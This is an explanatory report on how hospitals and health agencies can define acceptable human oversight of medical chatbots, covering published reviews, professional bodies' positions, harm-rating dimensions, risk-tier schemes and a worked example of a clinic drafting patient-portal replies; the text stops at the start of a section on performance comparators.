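# Defining acceptable human oversight of AI chatbots in clinical and public-health settings

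## Why reviews of medical chatbots ask for a definition of human oversight

A medical chatbot is a program that answers health questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which has learned from huge collections of text to compose replies by repeatedly predicting the next word. General chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT cover almost any topic, including medicine, while some developers build or adapt models only for clinical work. Doctors and nurses use chatbots to draft notes, summarise records and test their thinking about a diagnosis. Patients ask them about symptoms, test results and medicines, often with no clinician present. A 2026 American Medical Association (AMA) survey found that 81% of physicians used some form of AI in their work, roughly double the share in 2023, according to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*.

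Chatbots can also produce statements that are fluent, confident and false, which computer scientists call hallucinations. Nothing in the wording distinguishes them from correct answers. Nearly all reviews of the field respond that humans must oversee the chatbot, but few specify who should check which outputs, when, how thoroughly, and with what power to stop the program. A hospital or health agency that wants to follow the recommendation has to work out those details itself.

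Human oversight means the arrangements by which named people check, correct, restrict or stop a chatbot's work. The reviewer is the person who checks its outputs, usually a clinician. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an output before it takes effect, as when a doctor reads a chatbot's draft reply to a patient before sending it. With a human on the loop, the chatbot acts first and a person supervises and can step in, as when a nurse reviews calls that a chatbot has already made to patients at home. Escalation means handing a case from the chatbot to a person when a stated condition is met. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, and a reviewer who has it will let through errors that the review is meant to catch.

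### The 2024 review and its proposal

*The ethics of ChatGPT in medicine and healthcare* (Haltaufderheide and Ranisch, 2024), a systematic review in npj Digital Medicine, proposes putting the definition of human oversight at the centre of the debate. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch, at the University of Potsdam, wanted to know where researchers had tested or proposed language models in health care, and which benefits and harms mattered ethically. In July 2023 they searched preprint servers and six databases, including MEDLINE and the Philosopher's Index, for records that mentioned ChatGPT or large language models together with ethics or morals. They found 796 records, or 738 without duplicates. They read 158 of these in full and kept 53, excluding work that dealt only with medical education, academic writing or plagiarism. They then coded each text for the people involved, the values at stake,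 the arguments and the recommendations, and grouped the codes into themes.

The applications fell into four fields. The clinical field covers triage, risk prediction, diagnosis, treatment planning and patient consultations. One proposal was to have a model sort people arriving at an emergency department, using the free-text notes that staff write on arrival. Every author who discussed prediction and triage wanted close human oversight, and some who wrote on diagnosis wanted clinicians to validate each item a model generates. Currie, a writer on nuclear medicine and radiology cited in the review, observed that clinicians were going ahead largely without guidelines, so the outcome depended on whether each clinician could recognise a wrong answer.

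In the second field, patient support, chatbots explain conditions, translate, and help people judge how urgent their symptoms are. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch found that the literature on this use was more critical than the literature on professional use, and that views varied by specialty. Researchers in otolaryngology and infectious disease found ChatGPT's answers short on detail but harmless. Those in pharmacology and mental health saw greater danger, and a study of eye emergencies found that ChatGPT could not reliably rank cases by urgency. The third field is help for health professionals and researchers, such as writing discharge summaries, filling in forms and summarizing the literature. Chatbots might save time here, but they could also lead to loss of skill and distort sources. The fourth field is public health, where uses range from health campaigns to outbreak monitoring and mass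 misinformation is a particular concern.

Concerns about fairness, bias, harm to patients, transparency and privacy recur across all four, and writers on AI ethics raise them about most kinds of AI. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch single out convincing falsehoods as distinctive of language models, a problem made worse by the difficulty of validating the output of a system whose workings nobody can inspect. This is why their sources so often call for human oversight.

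They agree with the demand but argue that making it is easier than "comprehending the scope of what this entails". They recommend that the ethics debate turn to defining acceptable human oversight and validation across different uses and users, and they name the factors the definition should depend on.

Five factors matter when someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines mix safely. The first is the user's expertise, since a pharmacist can recognise an odd answer that a patient would usually miss. The second is the domain, because loose wording does less damage in general health education than in psychiatry. The third is the risk from a wrong answer, which could be a stomach ache or a haemorrhage, depending on the drugs. The fourth is the alternative to the chatbot, which might be a pharmacist on the telephone, a leaflet, or nothing. The fifth is how much uncertainty people in that setting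 can tolerate. An answer of "probably fine" may be enough for a general enquiry but not for a prescription.

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch point out that doctors working without AI also misdiagnose, so a chatbot should be judged by how reliable it is compared with what it would replace. They found that their sources left open whether, and under what circumstances, the chatbot would be more reliable. Some of those sources argue that in countries with few psychiatrists, the alternative to a mental-health chatbot may be no care at all. If so, banning unsupervised use would protect patients from bad advice but also deprive them of the only advice available, and a general call for oversight does not help decide whether to impose such a ban.

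Haltaufderheide and Ranisch also describe the spread of language models in medicine as a "social experiment", a term from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, because the full benefits and risks become visible only after wide adoption. They question whether all the experimenting is necessary or justified, particularly when researchers enter real patients' data into ChatGPT to see what it can do. Because adoption is an experiment, they conclude, institutions should introduce chatbots step by step and learn as they go. A definition of oversight therefore needs rules for its own revision.

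The proposal lists the variables but gives no values for them. It also leaves open who should set the values and how to weigh one variable against another, for instance when a use is risky but the alternative is worse. This is reasonable for a research agenda, but someone drafting a hospital's policy cannot apply the proposal as it stands.

### What the review can support

For the 2024 review, both authors independently screened the first 10% of the records. The first author then screened the remaining 90% alone and extracted most of the data. A second screener might have kept other papers. This is unlikely to change the broad themes, which many sources share, but it weakens any finding that no paper addressed a particular question.

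The sources are a larger problem. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch list 11 letters and six editorials among the 53 records, and they classify 22 records as preprints and only ten as peer reviewed. Many of the calls for oversight are therefore opinions, written within months of ChatGPT's release by people who had seldom watched anyone oversee a chatbot. They are good evidence of what worried the profession in 2023, but not that oversight works. Of the 53 records, 36 have first authors in North America or Europe. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch acknowledge this skew, which matters most for the comparison with "no care at all".

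*Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (2026), an umbrella review (a review of reviews) from Newcastle University, was harsher. It rated Haltaufderheide and Ranisch "critically low" on AMSTAR-2, a 16-question checklist for judging systematic reviews. That rating is less damning than it looks, because 40 of the 42 reviews in the set received it and the checklist was designed with reviews of treatments in mind. Its questions about statistical pooling and bias in trials fit a survey of ethical arguments badly. The checklist does cover one weakness, the use of a single screener, but that doesn't affect whether oversight needs defining.

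The more serious objection is that the 53 sources are old. They deal mostly with ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and a few deal with still older models. Several of their criticisms no longer apply. Authors objected that the models had no internet access, lacked recent information, and could not ask the user clarifying questions, but current chatbots routinely search the web and ask follow-up questions. A case for oversight that rests on such defects will weaken with every release.

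One reason that does not depend on the generation of the model is the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people do when they use it. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026) reports an experiment in which members of the public used language models to identify the condition in a medical scenario. Participants named a correct condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. The same models, tested alone, were right 94.9% of the time. A stronger model has little room to improve on that, so most of the shortfall must come from how people and models interact. The user's expertise, the first of the 2024 variables, therefore remains as relevant as it was.

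Chatbots' answers can also be unstable. A September 2026 editorial, *Generative AI and large language models in medicine*, cites research on tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists plan cancer treatment, in which models' answers varied substantially when researchers repeated the same question. A system that changes an important recommendation when nothing about the patient has changed is a problem even if its average score is good. Updates add to the problem because the company hosting a model can change it without notice, as Mourão and Juliasse note, and the product in use may then differ from the one tested.

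A good average score can also hide serious errors. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation*, a scoping review from August 2026, gives the example of a model that scores well overall but occasionally recommends an exercise the patient must not do or misses a warning sign. Better models make such errors less often, but the errors are no less serious. The stakes also still differ from task to task, and the September editorial holds that tools for administrative quality work and tools that influence diagnosis cannot be governed in the same way. How much uncertainty a patient or a health service should tolerate is a value judgement, so better models will not settle it.

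There is also still little evidence from practice. Mourão and Juliasse cite a count of 4,609 clinical studies of language models that appeared between January 2022 and September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials with real patient data.

### Whether later reviews define it

Reviews have continued to call for human oversight even as the models that first prompted the demand have been superseded. The Newcastle team searched in February 2025 and again in February 2026, found 448 reviews and included 42. Most of the 42 emphasised that language models need human oversight, and several described the models as suitable only as a supplementary tool. Most also advocated guidelines, but none examined an actual guideline or tried to write one. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* remarks that research could drive this work instead of reacting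 to it.

The agreement among the 42 reviews is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Forty were rated critically low and the other two low, and the team had low or very low certainty in all of them. Because of poor reporting, the team couldn't calculate how much the reviews relied on the same underlying studies. The umbrella review establishes only that reviews in many specialties, from plastic surgery to psychiatry, tend to make this recommendation.

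*Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders* (Triantafyllidis, Segkouli and colleagues, 2025) found the same result in a smaller set of reviews. It included five systematic reviews, which together covered 81 tools, 70 of them for mental health. All five held that language models must work under continuous human supervision. The mental-health reviews stressed emergencies, while those on heart disease and cancer stressed the validation of diagnoses. In cancer care, agreement between a model and a tumour board reached 95% on fictional patients and 70% on real ones.

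Triantafyllidis and colleagues go slightly further than most in describing what supervision should involve. They ask for "clearly defined escalation procedures for high-risk outputs" and give suicidal thinking and diagnostic recommendations as examples, but they do not define any procedures. A clinic following this advice would still have to decide which words or scores should trigger a handover, who receives the case overnight, and how soon that person must act.

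*A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* (Fareed, Fatima and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework with four layers: human oversight, regulation, technical safeguards and accountability. The oversight layer consists of clinician review, informed consent and workshops in which users help to design the tool. All three are worthwhile, but they do different things. A patient's consent does not correct a chatbot's errors, and design workshops end before the chatbot is in use. An institution could still do any one of the three and claim to have oversight.

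Research on cancer chatbots shows that problem most clearly. In *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined 24 reports on chatbots that offer psychological support to people with cancer. Fifteen reported human or expert oversight. When Shen and colleagues separated who did the overseeing from what that person did, they found six kinds of oversight: developing the content, validating it, reviewing responses, monitoring conversations, supervising clinically and referring patients onward. The term could describe a psychologist who edits a script before launch or a nurse who watches live conversations. The researchers therefore warn against assuming that all 15 reports describe clinically monitored systems. Only eight reports described what happens when a patient is in crisis, and four reported or planned any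 evaluation of safety. The researchers ask that future studies define who is responsible for oversight and referral.

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a May 2026 scoping review, covered 21 purpose-built mental-health chatbots and found that most relied on minimal or poorly specified safeguards. Hardly any study monitored harmful events systematically, so the extent of harm is unknown.

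Some recent reviews offer a full or partial definition of oversight. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (March 2026) defines human-in-the-loop oversight as the continued involvement of qualified professionals, who review outputs and correct them "when necessary" before they influence care. This usefully specifies when review should happen, but it leaves the reviewer to judge when correction is necessary and sets no standard for how often the reviewer may be wrong. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (June 2026) says clinicians should be able to review, correct and override outputs, again when necessary. *Large Language Models in Lung Cancer* (2025) is close to the 2024 proposal. It calls for ethical frameworks that fit each medical scenario and the thresholds acceptable to patients, starting with low-risk tasks.

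*Balancing Innovation and Control* (October 2025) concedes that a human need not check every output and suggests tiers of oversight that rise with the potential harm. It also recommends a human in the loop as a safeguard against automation bias, which is odd, since automation bias is a weakness of that same human. The rehabilitation review turns oversight into working controls: a log of model versions, clinician sign-off, explicit escalation routes, monitoring of overrides and near misses, and revalidation after updates. This is the right kind of list, but each entry still needs a name or a number before staff can follow it, such as who signs and how many overrides should prompt an inquiry.

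### What professional bodies have added

The American Medical Association's (AMA) delegates directed it to "develop and disseminate a list of definitions for key concepts" in medical AI and its oversight, according to the AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*. In June 2026 the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, called for "meaningful physician oversight" whenever AI helps to make a clinical decision or review an insurance claim. The phrase implies that some oversight is not meaningful, but it doesn't define the difference.

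The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), whose members work on health data and software, goes further in a set of proposed policy positions. *Comprehensive Application of Human Oversight for AI in Clinical Decision Support Tools* calls the human in the loop a concept that is "widely endorsed but poorly defined", citing the journal NEJM AI. AMIA's own definition of human oversight adds little, since it amounts to a process in which a qualified person or group oversees AI systems, but AMIA also splits the loop into four, which is more useful.

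- The design loop brings clinicians and patients into building and refining the tool.
- The clinical loop is the point of care: who starts the prompt, who receives and interprets the output, and whether the clinician accepts, modifies or overrides it.
- The governance loop decides which tool goes into use and where, who approves it, on what evidence and with what trade-offs.
- The learning loop runs after launch and covers who monitors performance, who detects drift (a change in performance over time), who manages updates and who bears responsibility when the model changes.

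Most people who ask for a human in the loop have only the clinical loop in mind. A doctor checking a draft at the end of a clinic cannot see that last week's update made the drafts worse for patients who write in Spanish. Someone in the learning loop can, if the institution has assigned that job. The four loops are a good way to locate the questions about oversight, but not to answer them. The minimum requirements AMIA adds, including transparency about training data, a clear statement of intended use and clinical validation, mostly describe the tool rather than the work of the person overseeing it.

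AMIA holds that higher potential harm calls for more human oversight, and also that the degree of human supervision determines how risky a tool is. If both principles apply together, a hospital can assign a clinician to glance at the outputs, declare the tool lower-risk for that reason, and then use the lower rating to justify doing little more than glancing. Anyone adopting these principles can avoid this circularity by first rating the potential harm as though no one reviewed the outputs, and then deciding how much review it calls for.

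The labels for who acts first are not yet uniform. A companion graphic, AMIA's *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, distinguishes in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, with out of the loop meaning that the AI decides and acts with no human review. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use the first two terms in much the same way but replace the third with "automated", meaning a system that works at scale and still refers some cases to staff under established rules. They add a silent stage, in which the tool runs in the background and nobody acts on its output. They also restrict "human" to health-system staff, so a patient who reads a chatbot's advice and decides whether to follow it is not a human in the loop. This exclusion matters a great deal for products that patients use alone.

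Criticism of the clinician's role has grown at the same time. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that the phrase in its title moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* presents a commentary that lists the conditions needed for a clinician's involvement to protect anyone.

The "accountability charter" proposed by Mourão and Juliasse comes closest to a complete specification. Before putting a language model into use, a health system would complete the charter, stating the intended and excluded uses, the risk tier, the evidence, the oversight design, the responsible parties by name and the conditions for suspension. Mourão and Juliasse derived it from regulations, ethical frameworks and empirical studies, without a formal consensus process, and no institution has yet tested it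 prospectively, so it is best read as a well-made template.

### The items a definition must specify

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch's variables, AMIA's loops and the charter overlap enough to give a working list. The items below are in the order they need to be decided, because each choice constrains the later ones. Setting a performance standard requires knowing the harm, and choosing when to review requires knowing how often the chatbot errs.

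1. The use: which task, for which users, in which setting, and which uses are off limits.
2. The harm that a wrong, missing or late answer could do, rated as though no reviewer would catch it.
3. The performance standard, meaning the measured level that the chatbot must reach, with the metric and the comparator named.
4. The timing of review: before or after an output takes effect, and for every output or only a share of them.
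5. The conditions that reviewers need in order to catch errors, and the measurement that will show whether they do.
6. The rules for changing the amount of review: what evidence allows less, what event brings it back, and what follows an update of the model.
7. The substitute for individual review where no clinician sees the exchange, as when a patient consults a chatbot at home or a health agency's chatbot answers the public.
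8. The people who answer for each kind of failure, by name or post, and who among them can switch the chatbot off.

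## Describing the use and rating the possible harm

The first step in defining oversight is to describe a single use of the chatbot, in enough detail that a stranger could tell which tasks it includes. A hospital needs this description to know what it is approving, because one model can do many jobs. Among the 28 studies in *Large Language Models in Lung Cancer*, researchers had versions of ChatGPT extract tumour findings from scan reports, answer patients' questions about surgery, work out how far a cancer had spread and write a nursing care plan. A nurse who knows the patient can catch a mistake in the care plan, but a patient reading about surgery at home probably can't catch one in the chatbot's answer.

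Regulators of medical devices also start from a description. IMDRF (2024), an international forum of device regulators, outlined a method in which the manufacturer first describes the software and its purpose, then derives the risks from that description. IMDRF published the final version as *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). According to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, IMDRF did not mean it as a checklist. A clinic needs something closer to a checklist, because the people who will apply the description are busy and most did not write it.

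### An example: drafting replies to patients

In a hypothetical example, a clinic uses a chatbot to draft 1,000 replies a week to messages patients send through an online portal. Of these drafts, 2%, or 20 a week, contain a clinically significant error. The clinic's description of this use has six entries.

- Who types? The patient, in free text. The portal adds recent notes and the medication list before passing the message to the chatbot.
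- Who reads the output? A nurse on message duty, then the patient.
- Who acts on it? Mostly the patient, who may turn up on Tuesday, stop a tablet or stay at home.
- What can they check? The nurse can open the record or telephone the patient. The patient can check very little.
- What is excluded? Changing a dose, naming a new diagnosis, and deciding which messages staff should read first.
- What happens when the tool is unavailable? The nurses write the replies themselves.

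The entry on what happens if the chatbot is unavailable is easy to leave out. A clinic that cuts its message staff once the chatbot starts drafting replies has no fallback, and its managers will hesitate to switch the chatbot off even when its drafts become unreliable.

The exclusions can be copied from real statements. TORTUS, a British company, makes software that transcribes consultations and drafts notes from them. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published the company's statement of purpose in *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a collection of companies' own accounts. TORTUS names the users (licensed health professionals), the input (consultations) and the outputs (notes and referral letters), and rules out replacing a professional's decisions on diagnosis, monitoring, prescriptions or treatment. For portal messages, the narrative review *Implementing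 Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* supports only a supervised trial with a clear escalation route, in which a clinician reviews and edits every draft. It excludes autonomous triage and unreviewed treatment advice.

Such exclusions apply to the staff and the software, but they can't stop a patient from writing about something else. If a message mentions chest pain, any reply implies a judgement about urgency, even though the clinic has excluded triage.

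"Clinically significant" needs a definition too. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) has one that a clinic could adopt. A cancer specialist reviewed answers that an automated grader had marked wrong. The specialist counted an error as clinically significant if it could influence diagnostic reasoning, treatment decisions or patient management, and as insignificant if it was unlikely to affect judgement or care.

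The error rate depends heavily on how an error is defined. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) sorted the faults in real drafts at Stanford into 59 types, including lack of empathy and excessive brevity. A physician found at least one fault in 57 of 100 drafts. That figure is high because it counts trivial faults and because the researchers drew half the sample from drafts that an automated checker had already flagged. The clinic's 2% is assumed for the arithmetic, and a real clinic would have to measure its own rate.

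### The same model in three jobs

The clinic's model might also draft visit notes, suggest diagnoses to a specialist, and answer the public's questions on a website. The software is the same in each case, but the person best placed to catch an error is in a different position.

A doctor who checks a draft note was present at the consultation, remembers it, and may have a transcript, so can compare the note with what was said. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) shows how small additions to such software can change its use. One example is a tool that summarises a consultation for the clinician to correct before saving, which MHRA does not regard as a medical device. If the tool also offers "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses and treatments, MHRA does regard it as a device, even though the manufacturer displays a disclaimer. A further version files its own notes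 and orders follow-up tests with no clinician involved. MHRA advises considering each function separately, in light of its own purpose, risks and benefits.

A specialist who receives a suggested diagnosis has a harder task than a doctor correcting a note, because the specialist has no transcript to compare it with. The specialist has to judge whether the reasoning is sound, but the product MHRA describes shows little or none of it. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* gives a hypothetical case with a less experienced user. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department enters the symptoms of a patient with unusual chest pain. The chatbot lists muscle pain and anxiety as most likely, the doctor puts off the blood test for heart damage, and the heart attack is diagnosed late. The harm came from the order of the list, and a reviewer looking for false statements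 would miss it because every cause listed was possible.

A member of the public usually has neither a transcript nor medical training. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a tool that gives a layperson only an indicative diagnosis may still count as making a direct diagnosis.

The setting can also change how experts judge an answer. A statement that is true as general information can still be the wrong thing to tell a particular person. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a simulation in which eye specialists rated GPT-4's answers to common patient questions. Depending on the subspecialty, they judged 56% to 100% of the answers appropriate for a patient information website, but only 54% to 90% appropriate as replies to a patient's message.

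The law does not always reflect these differences. The MHRA treats a simple summariser as a medical device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis, but not an identical product sold without that claim. A hospital rating harm should base its rating on what its staff and patients will do with the output, regardless of how the maker advertises the product.

### Six dimensions of harm

Once the use is written down, the clinic can ask what harm an error could cause if no reviewer caught it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which physicians examined 356 of 7,545 AI-written visit notes and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected.

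A scale like that measures the severity of an error, whereas the label "clinically significant" applies equally to an unnecessary blood test and a fatal delay.

Likelihood is the dimension researchers measure most often, and they need to count omissions as well as false statements. The US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation. The model's hallucination rate was 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations were major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. The model omitted 3.5% of the sentences that held relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. The rates of major hallucinations and major omissions were therefore similar, at about 0.7% and 0.6%, but omissions are harder to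 notice because the missing text isn't there to arouse suspicion.

The longer an error takes to show, the harder it tends to be to reverse. A patient with the wrong appointment time finds out at the front desk, and staff can rebook. An allergy missing from a summary may go unnoticed for years, until someone prescribes the drug. Participants in the MHRA workshop also used allergies to illustrate that the seriousness of a summarising error depends on what the software was summarising. An average error rate for summaries doesn't show these differences in seriousness.

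An isolated error in one draft affects one patient, but if the model consistently underrates a particular drug reaction, everyone who asks about it gets the same bad advice. The workshop's participants warned that even a low error rate can put many patients at risk when a tool is widely used. Stanford's outpatient portal carried 246,588 message threads in three months, or roughly 19,000 a week. If a chatbot drafted a reply to every thread and 2% of the drafts contained errors, about 380 drafts a week would be faulty, compared with 20 in the small clinic. The numbers are larger still when a health agency addresses a whole population.

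Finally, errors affect some groups of patients more than others. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch cite an experiment in which ChatGPT and another language model, Foresight, showed racial bias against Black patients, and they note that training data over-represent wealthy, English-speaking countries. An overall error rate of 2% could therefore hide a much higher rate among patients who write in a second language. Most institutions won't know about such differences, because few researchers check for them. A 2026 review of 49 studies that used language models to grade medical text found that only one had assessed demographic bias.

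The table applies the six dimensions to three kinds of message the clinic receives. The ratings are illustrative judgements, and a real clinic would make its own with its nurses and patients.

| | Appointment question | Medication side effect | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually inconvenience; worse if it delays an urgent scan | Anything from a dry mouth to a major bleed | Death or lasting heart damage |
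| Likelihood | Low, since the facts are in the booking system | Moderate, since the answer depends on dose, other drugs and illnesses | Moderate, since urgency is hard to judge from a short message |
| Reversibility | Staff can rebook | Usually good if someone acts in time | Often none |
| When an error shows | At the visit, or when the patient rings | Days or weeks later | Within hours, possibly too late |
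| People reached | One, or many if a booking rule is wrong | One, or everyone asking about that drug | One, or everyone who describes the pain in a similar way |
| Worst affected | People who travel far or lose pay to attend | Older people taking several medicines | People with unusual symptoms or limited English |
| Overall | Low | Medium, and high for warning signs such as bleeding | High |

The high rating for chest pain has some experimental support. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists made 156 assessments of the drafts, and judged that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm in 11 of them and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency wrong or failed to convey it, and GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to tell the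 patient to come in. The experiment took place in 2023, and current models probably err less often. The kind of error is still informative, because a draft can get every medical fact right and still fail to tell a patient who needs an ambulance to call one.

It seems safer to let a severe and irreversible outcome set the overall rating by itself, so the overall row is not an average of the rows above it. The common shortcut of multiplying severity by likelihood can give a rare death the same score as a frequent nuisance. The clinic also has to find out which kinds of replies contain its 20 weekly errors. If all of them are in replies about appointments, the tool is merely irritating, but one a week in a reply about chest pain would mean about 50 chances a year to miss a heart attack.

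### Two published schemes

A clinic can use published schemes that set the level of oversight according to the judged risk, rather than invent its own ratings. However, two of these schemes would give the clinic conflicting instructions.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for language models that grade the output of other models, but the tiers are general enough to try on a chatbot. Tier A covers research and education, where errors do not directly affect patients. Tier B covers work that affects care indirectly, such as summarising records for a clinician, and a person must verify the output before any clinical use. Tier C covers output that may directly inform decisions about care, including triage, diagnostic reasoning and medication safety alerts.

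Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, rate risk from low to high on a three-by-three grid. One axis is the model's influence, meaning the weight its output carries against other evidence. The other is the consequence of a wrong decision, which covers the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error before it causes harm. Lower risks require a human on the loop, and medium and medium-high risks require a human in the loop. The highest risks require a "human in command", where a person makes the decision and the model only advises. They stress that risk comes from using a system for a particular question and is not a fixed property of the system.

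The schemes rate the appointment question differently. Kandikatla and Radeljić give automated scheduling, one of their worked examples, medium influence, low consequence and a low-to-medium risk. Staff would watch for anomalies while the software ran. In MedJUDGE, a reply to a patient cannot be in Tier A because it is neither research nor education. It would be in Tier B at the lowest, and a person would have to verify every reply. For a clinic with hundreds of scheduling messages a week, the choice of scheme determines whether a nurse has to read them all. The grid is more sensible here because MedJUDGE has no tier for work that affects patients but can do them little harm.

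The chest pain message shows a weakness in the grid. The consequence is high, but the risk rating also depends on the model's influence. If the clinic holds that the draft is only one of several things the nurse considers, it can call the influence low, and the risk falls from high to medium. A system with complete control over something trivial gets the same rating. MedJUDGE puts output that may inform triage in Tier C, which fits this message better.

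A clinic could also move a dangerous use down a tier in MedJUDGE by promising to check the output. MedJUDGE puts "patient pre-screening" by risk in Tier B and support for triage in Tier C, though both sort patients by how ill they may be. The main difference is that Tier B assumes a person will verify the output. This is the same circularity as in AMIA's principles. The remedy in both schemes is to classify the draft as though it went straight to the patient. The influence of a chest-pain draft is then high, and the two schemes agree.

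There is no evidence that hospitals using either scheme harm fewer patients. Neither scheme bases the level of risk on whether harm is reversible, how many people are reached or who is worst affected, although Li and colleagues require tests for demographic bias once the tier is set.

### Broad tiers or separate ratings

Broad tiers are quick to apply, which helps when employees think of new uses faster than a committee can review them. Staff can remember three categories, and two committees are more likely to agree on one of three labels than on a score out of a hundred. A scheme won't protect many patients if people can't follow it, and participants in the MHRA workshop found the existing rules for classifying devices complex and hard to navigate. They asked for flowcharts and more objective terms.

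Rating each use separately makes sense because a broad label can group together uses that differ in how much harm they could cause. "Patient communication," for example, covers both giving parking instructions and replying to a patient about chest pain. If the clinic gives the whole category a high rating, nurses spend their attention on parking instructions, but if it gives a low one, the chest-pain reply gets too little scrutiny.

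The clinic can combine these positions by rating each use on the six dimensions and then placing it in one of three or four tiers, each with its own oversight requirements. Staff follow the requirements for the tier and can consult the ratings to see why a use was placed there. Two uses need separate entries only if they belong in different tiers.

Messages do not arrive labeled by type. A patient may write, "Can I move Thursday's appointment? The tightness in my chest is worse on the stairs." Routing this to the low-risk queue because it contains the word "appointment" is a bad triage decision. Sorting messages by type is therefore a separate use, and its harm rating should match that of the most dangerous message it could misplace. Until the clinic has tested a sorting method, it should give all unsorted messages the chest-pain rating. This is expensive, which gives the clinic a reason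 to pay for good sorting, perhaps by having patients choose from a menu before they write and by checking every message for warning words whatever they choose.

### When the use outgrows the approval

A harm rating is no longer reliable if people start using the tool for a different job. The VA, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, is a clear recent example. It gave staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that might involve patient information. Its AI leaders compared them to search engines. The VA did not class them as "high-impact", the federal government's term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect health or safety, among other things. The tools were therefore not subject to the testing, monitoring and additional human oversight that the class requires.

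Inspectors from the VA Office of Inspector General then looked at an internal application in which staff shared their prompts. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. The VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a dedicated tool that listens to visits and drafts notes. It had classed the scribe as high-impact and applied the safeguards. Staff were doing much the same job with two kinds of software, only one of which had safeguards. The inspectors rejected the comparison with a search engine because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool composes new text that can go into a patient's record.

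The VA itself ran presentations on using the tools in health care and circulated tips for clinical documentation, so disobedient staff are not to blame. One of its AI leaders told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", and a White House memorandum did tell agencies to remove needless bureaucracy. A doctor is better placed than a distant committee to judge a particular note, but sees only his or her own notes. If a popular prompt makes the model leave out allergies once in 200 notes, no individual user is likely to spot the pattern.

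The VA could not have spotted it either, because it had no measure of how widely staff used the tools for clinical work and no way to tell which records a chatbot had helped to write. Its safety reporting system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is poor evidence of safety, because the form had no category for AI and a safety manager might file an incident under the patient's outcome without knowing a chatbot was involved. The inspectors documented a risk but did not report any injured patients. In response, the VA began work on an AI category for incident reports and promised guidance on clinical use of the tools by April 2027.

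Use can also drift because the software does more than its makers intended. TORTUS distinguishes this from deliberately adding functions, and has tried to measure it. The company split notes from real consultations into short chunks and counted those with unsupported content that could plausibly influence a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. It found such content in 2.9% of chunks, and in 1.3% when a second program checked the note against the transcript. TORTUS was testing its own product, so the figures need independent confirmation, but a hospital could use the same method on any tool with a written purpose.

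Australian experience suggests that the problem extends beyond one company. The doctors' news site newsGP reports that users told the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), during a review that AI scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments beyond what the clinician had stated. The TGA treats software that presents or organises the complete patient record as clerical, but software that selects or prioritises parts of it to generate diagnostic suggestions as a medical device.

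In the message-drafting clinic, signs of drift would include a draft naming a condition that appears in neither the patient's message nor the record, a receptionist starting to use a tool meant for nurses, staff beginning to type their own questions into the tool, or an update adding a button for suggested treatments. Someone other than the patients has to watch for these signs. Participants in the MHRA workshop doubted that lay users would recognise when a product had left its approved purpose, and suggested that clinicians and the wider health system act as "smoke detectors".

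A clinic should also decide in advance what will prompt it to reassess the rating. According to RAPS, IMDRF's guidance calls for revisiting the risk when software is updated. That is necessary, but it would not have caught the VA's problem, which arose when staff found a new use for tools they already had. Reviewing actual prompts and drafts every few months would be more likely to catch such a problem, if the clinic keeps them and marks which record entries began as chatbot drafts.

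## Setting the performance standard

A clinic can use a harm rating to judge how much a wrong reply could matter, but it needs a performance standard to decide how many wrong replies are too many. "At least 95% accurate" is not enough, because it leaves out who or what the chatbot has to match and which errors count.

### Four comparators

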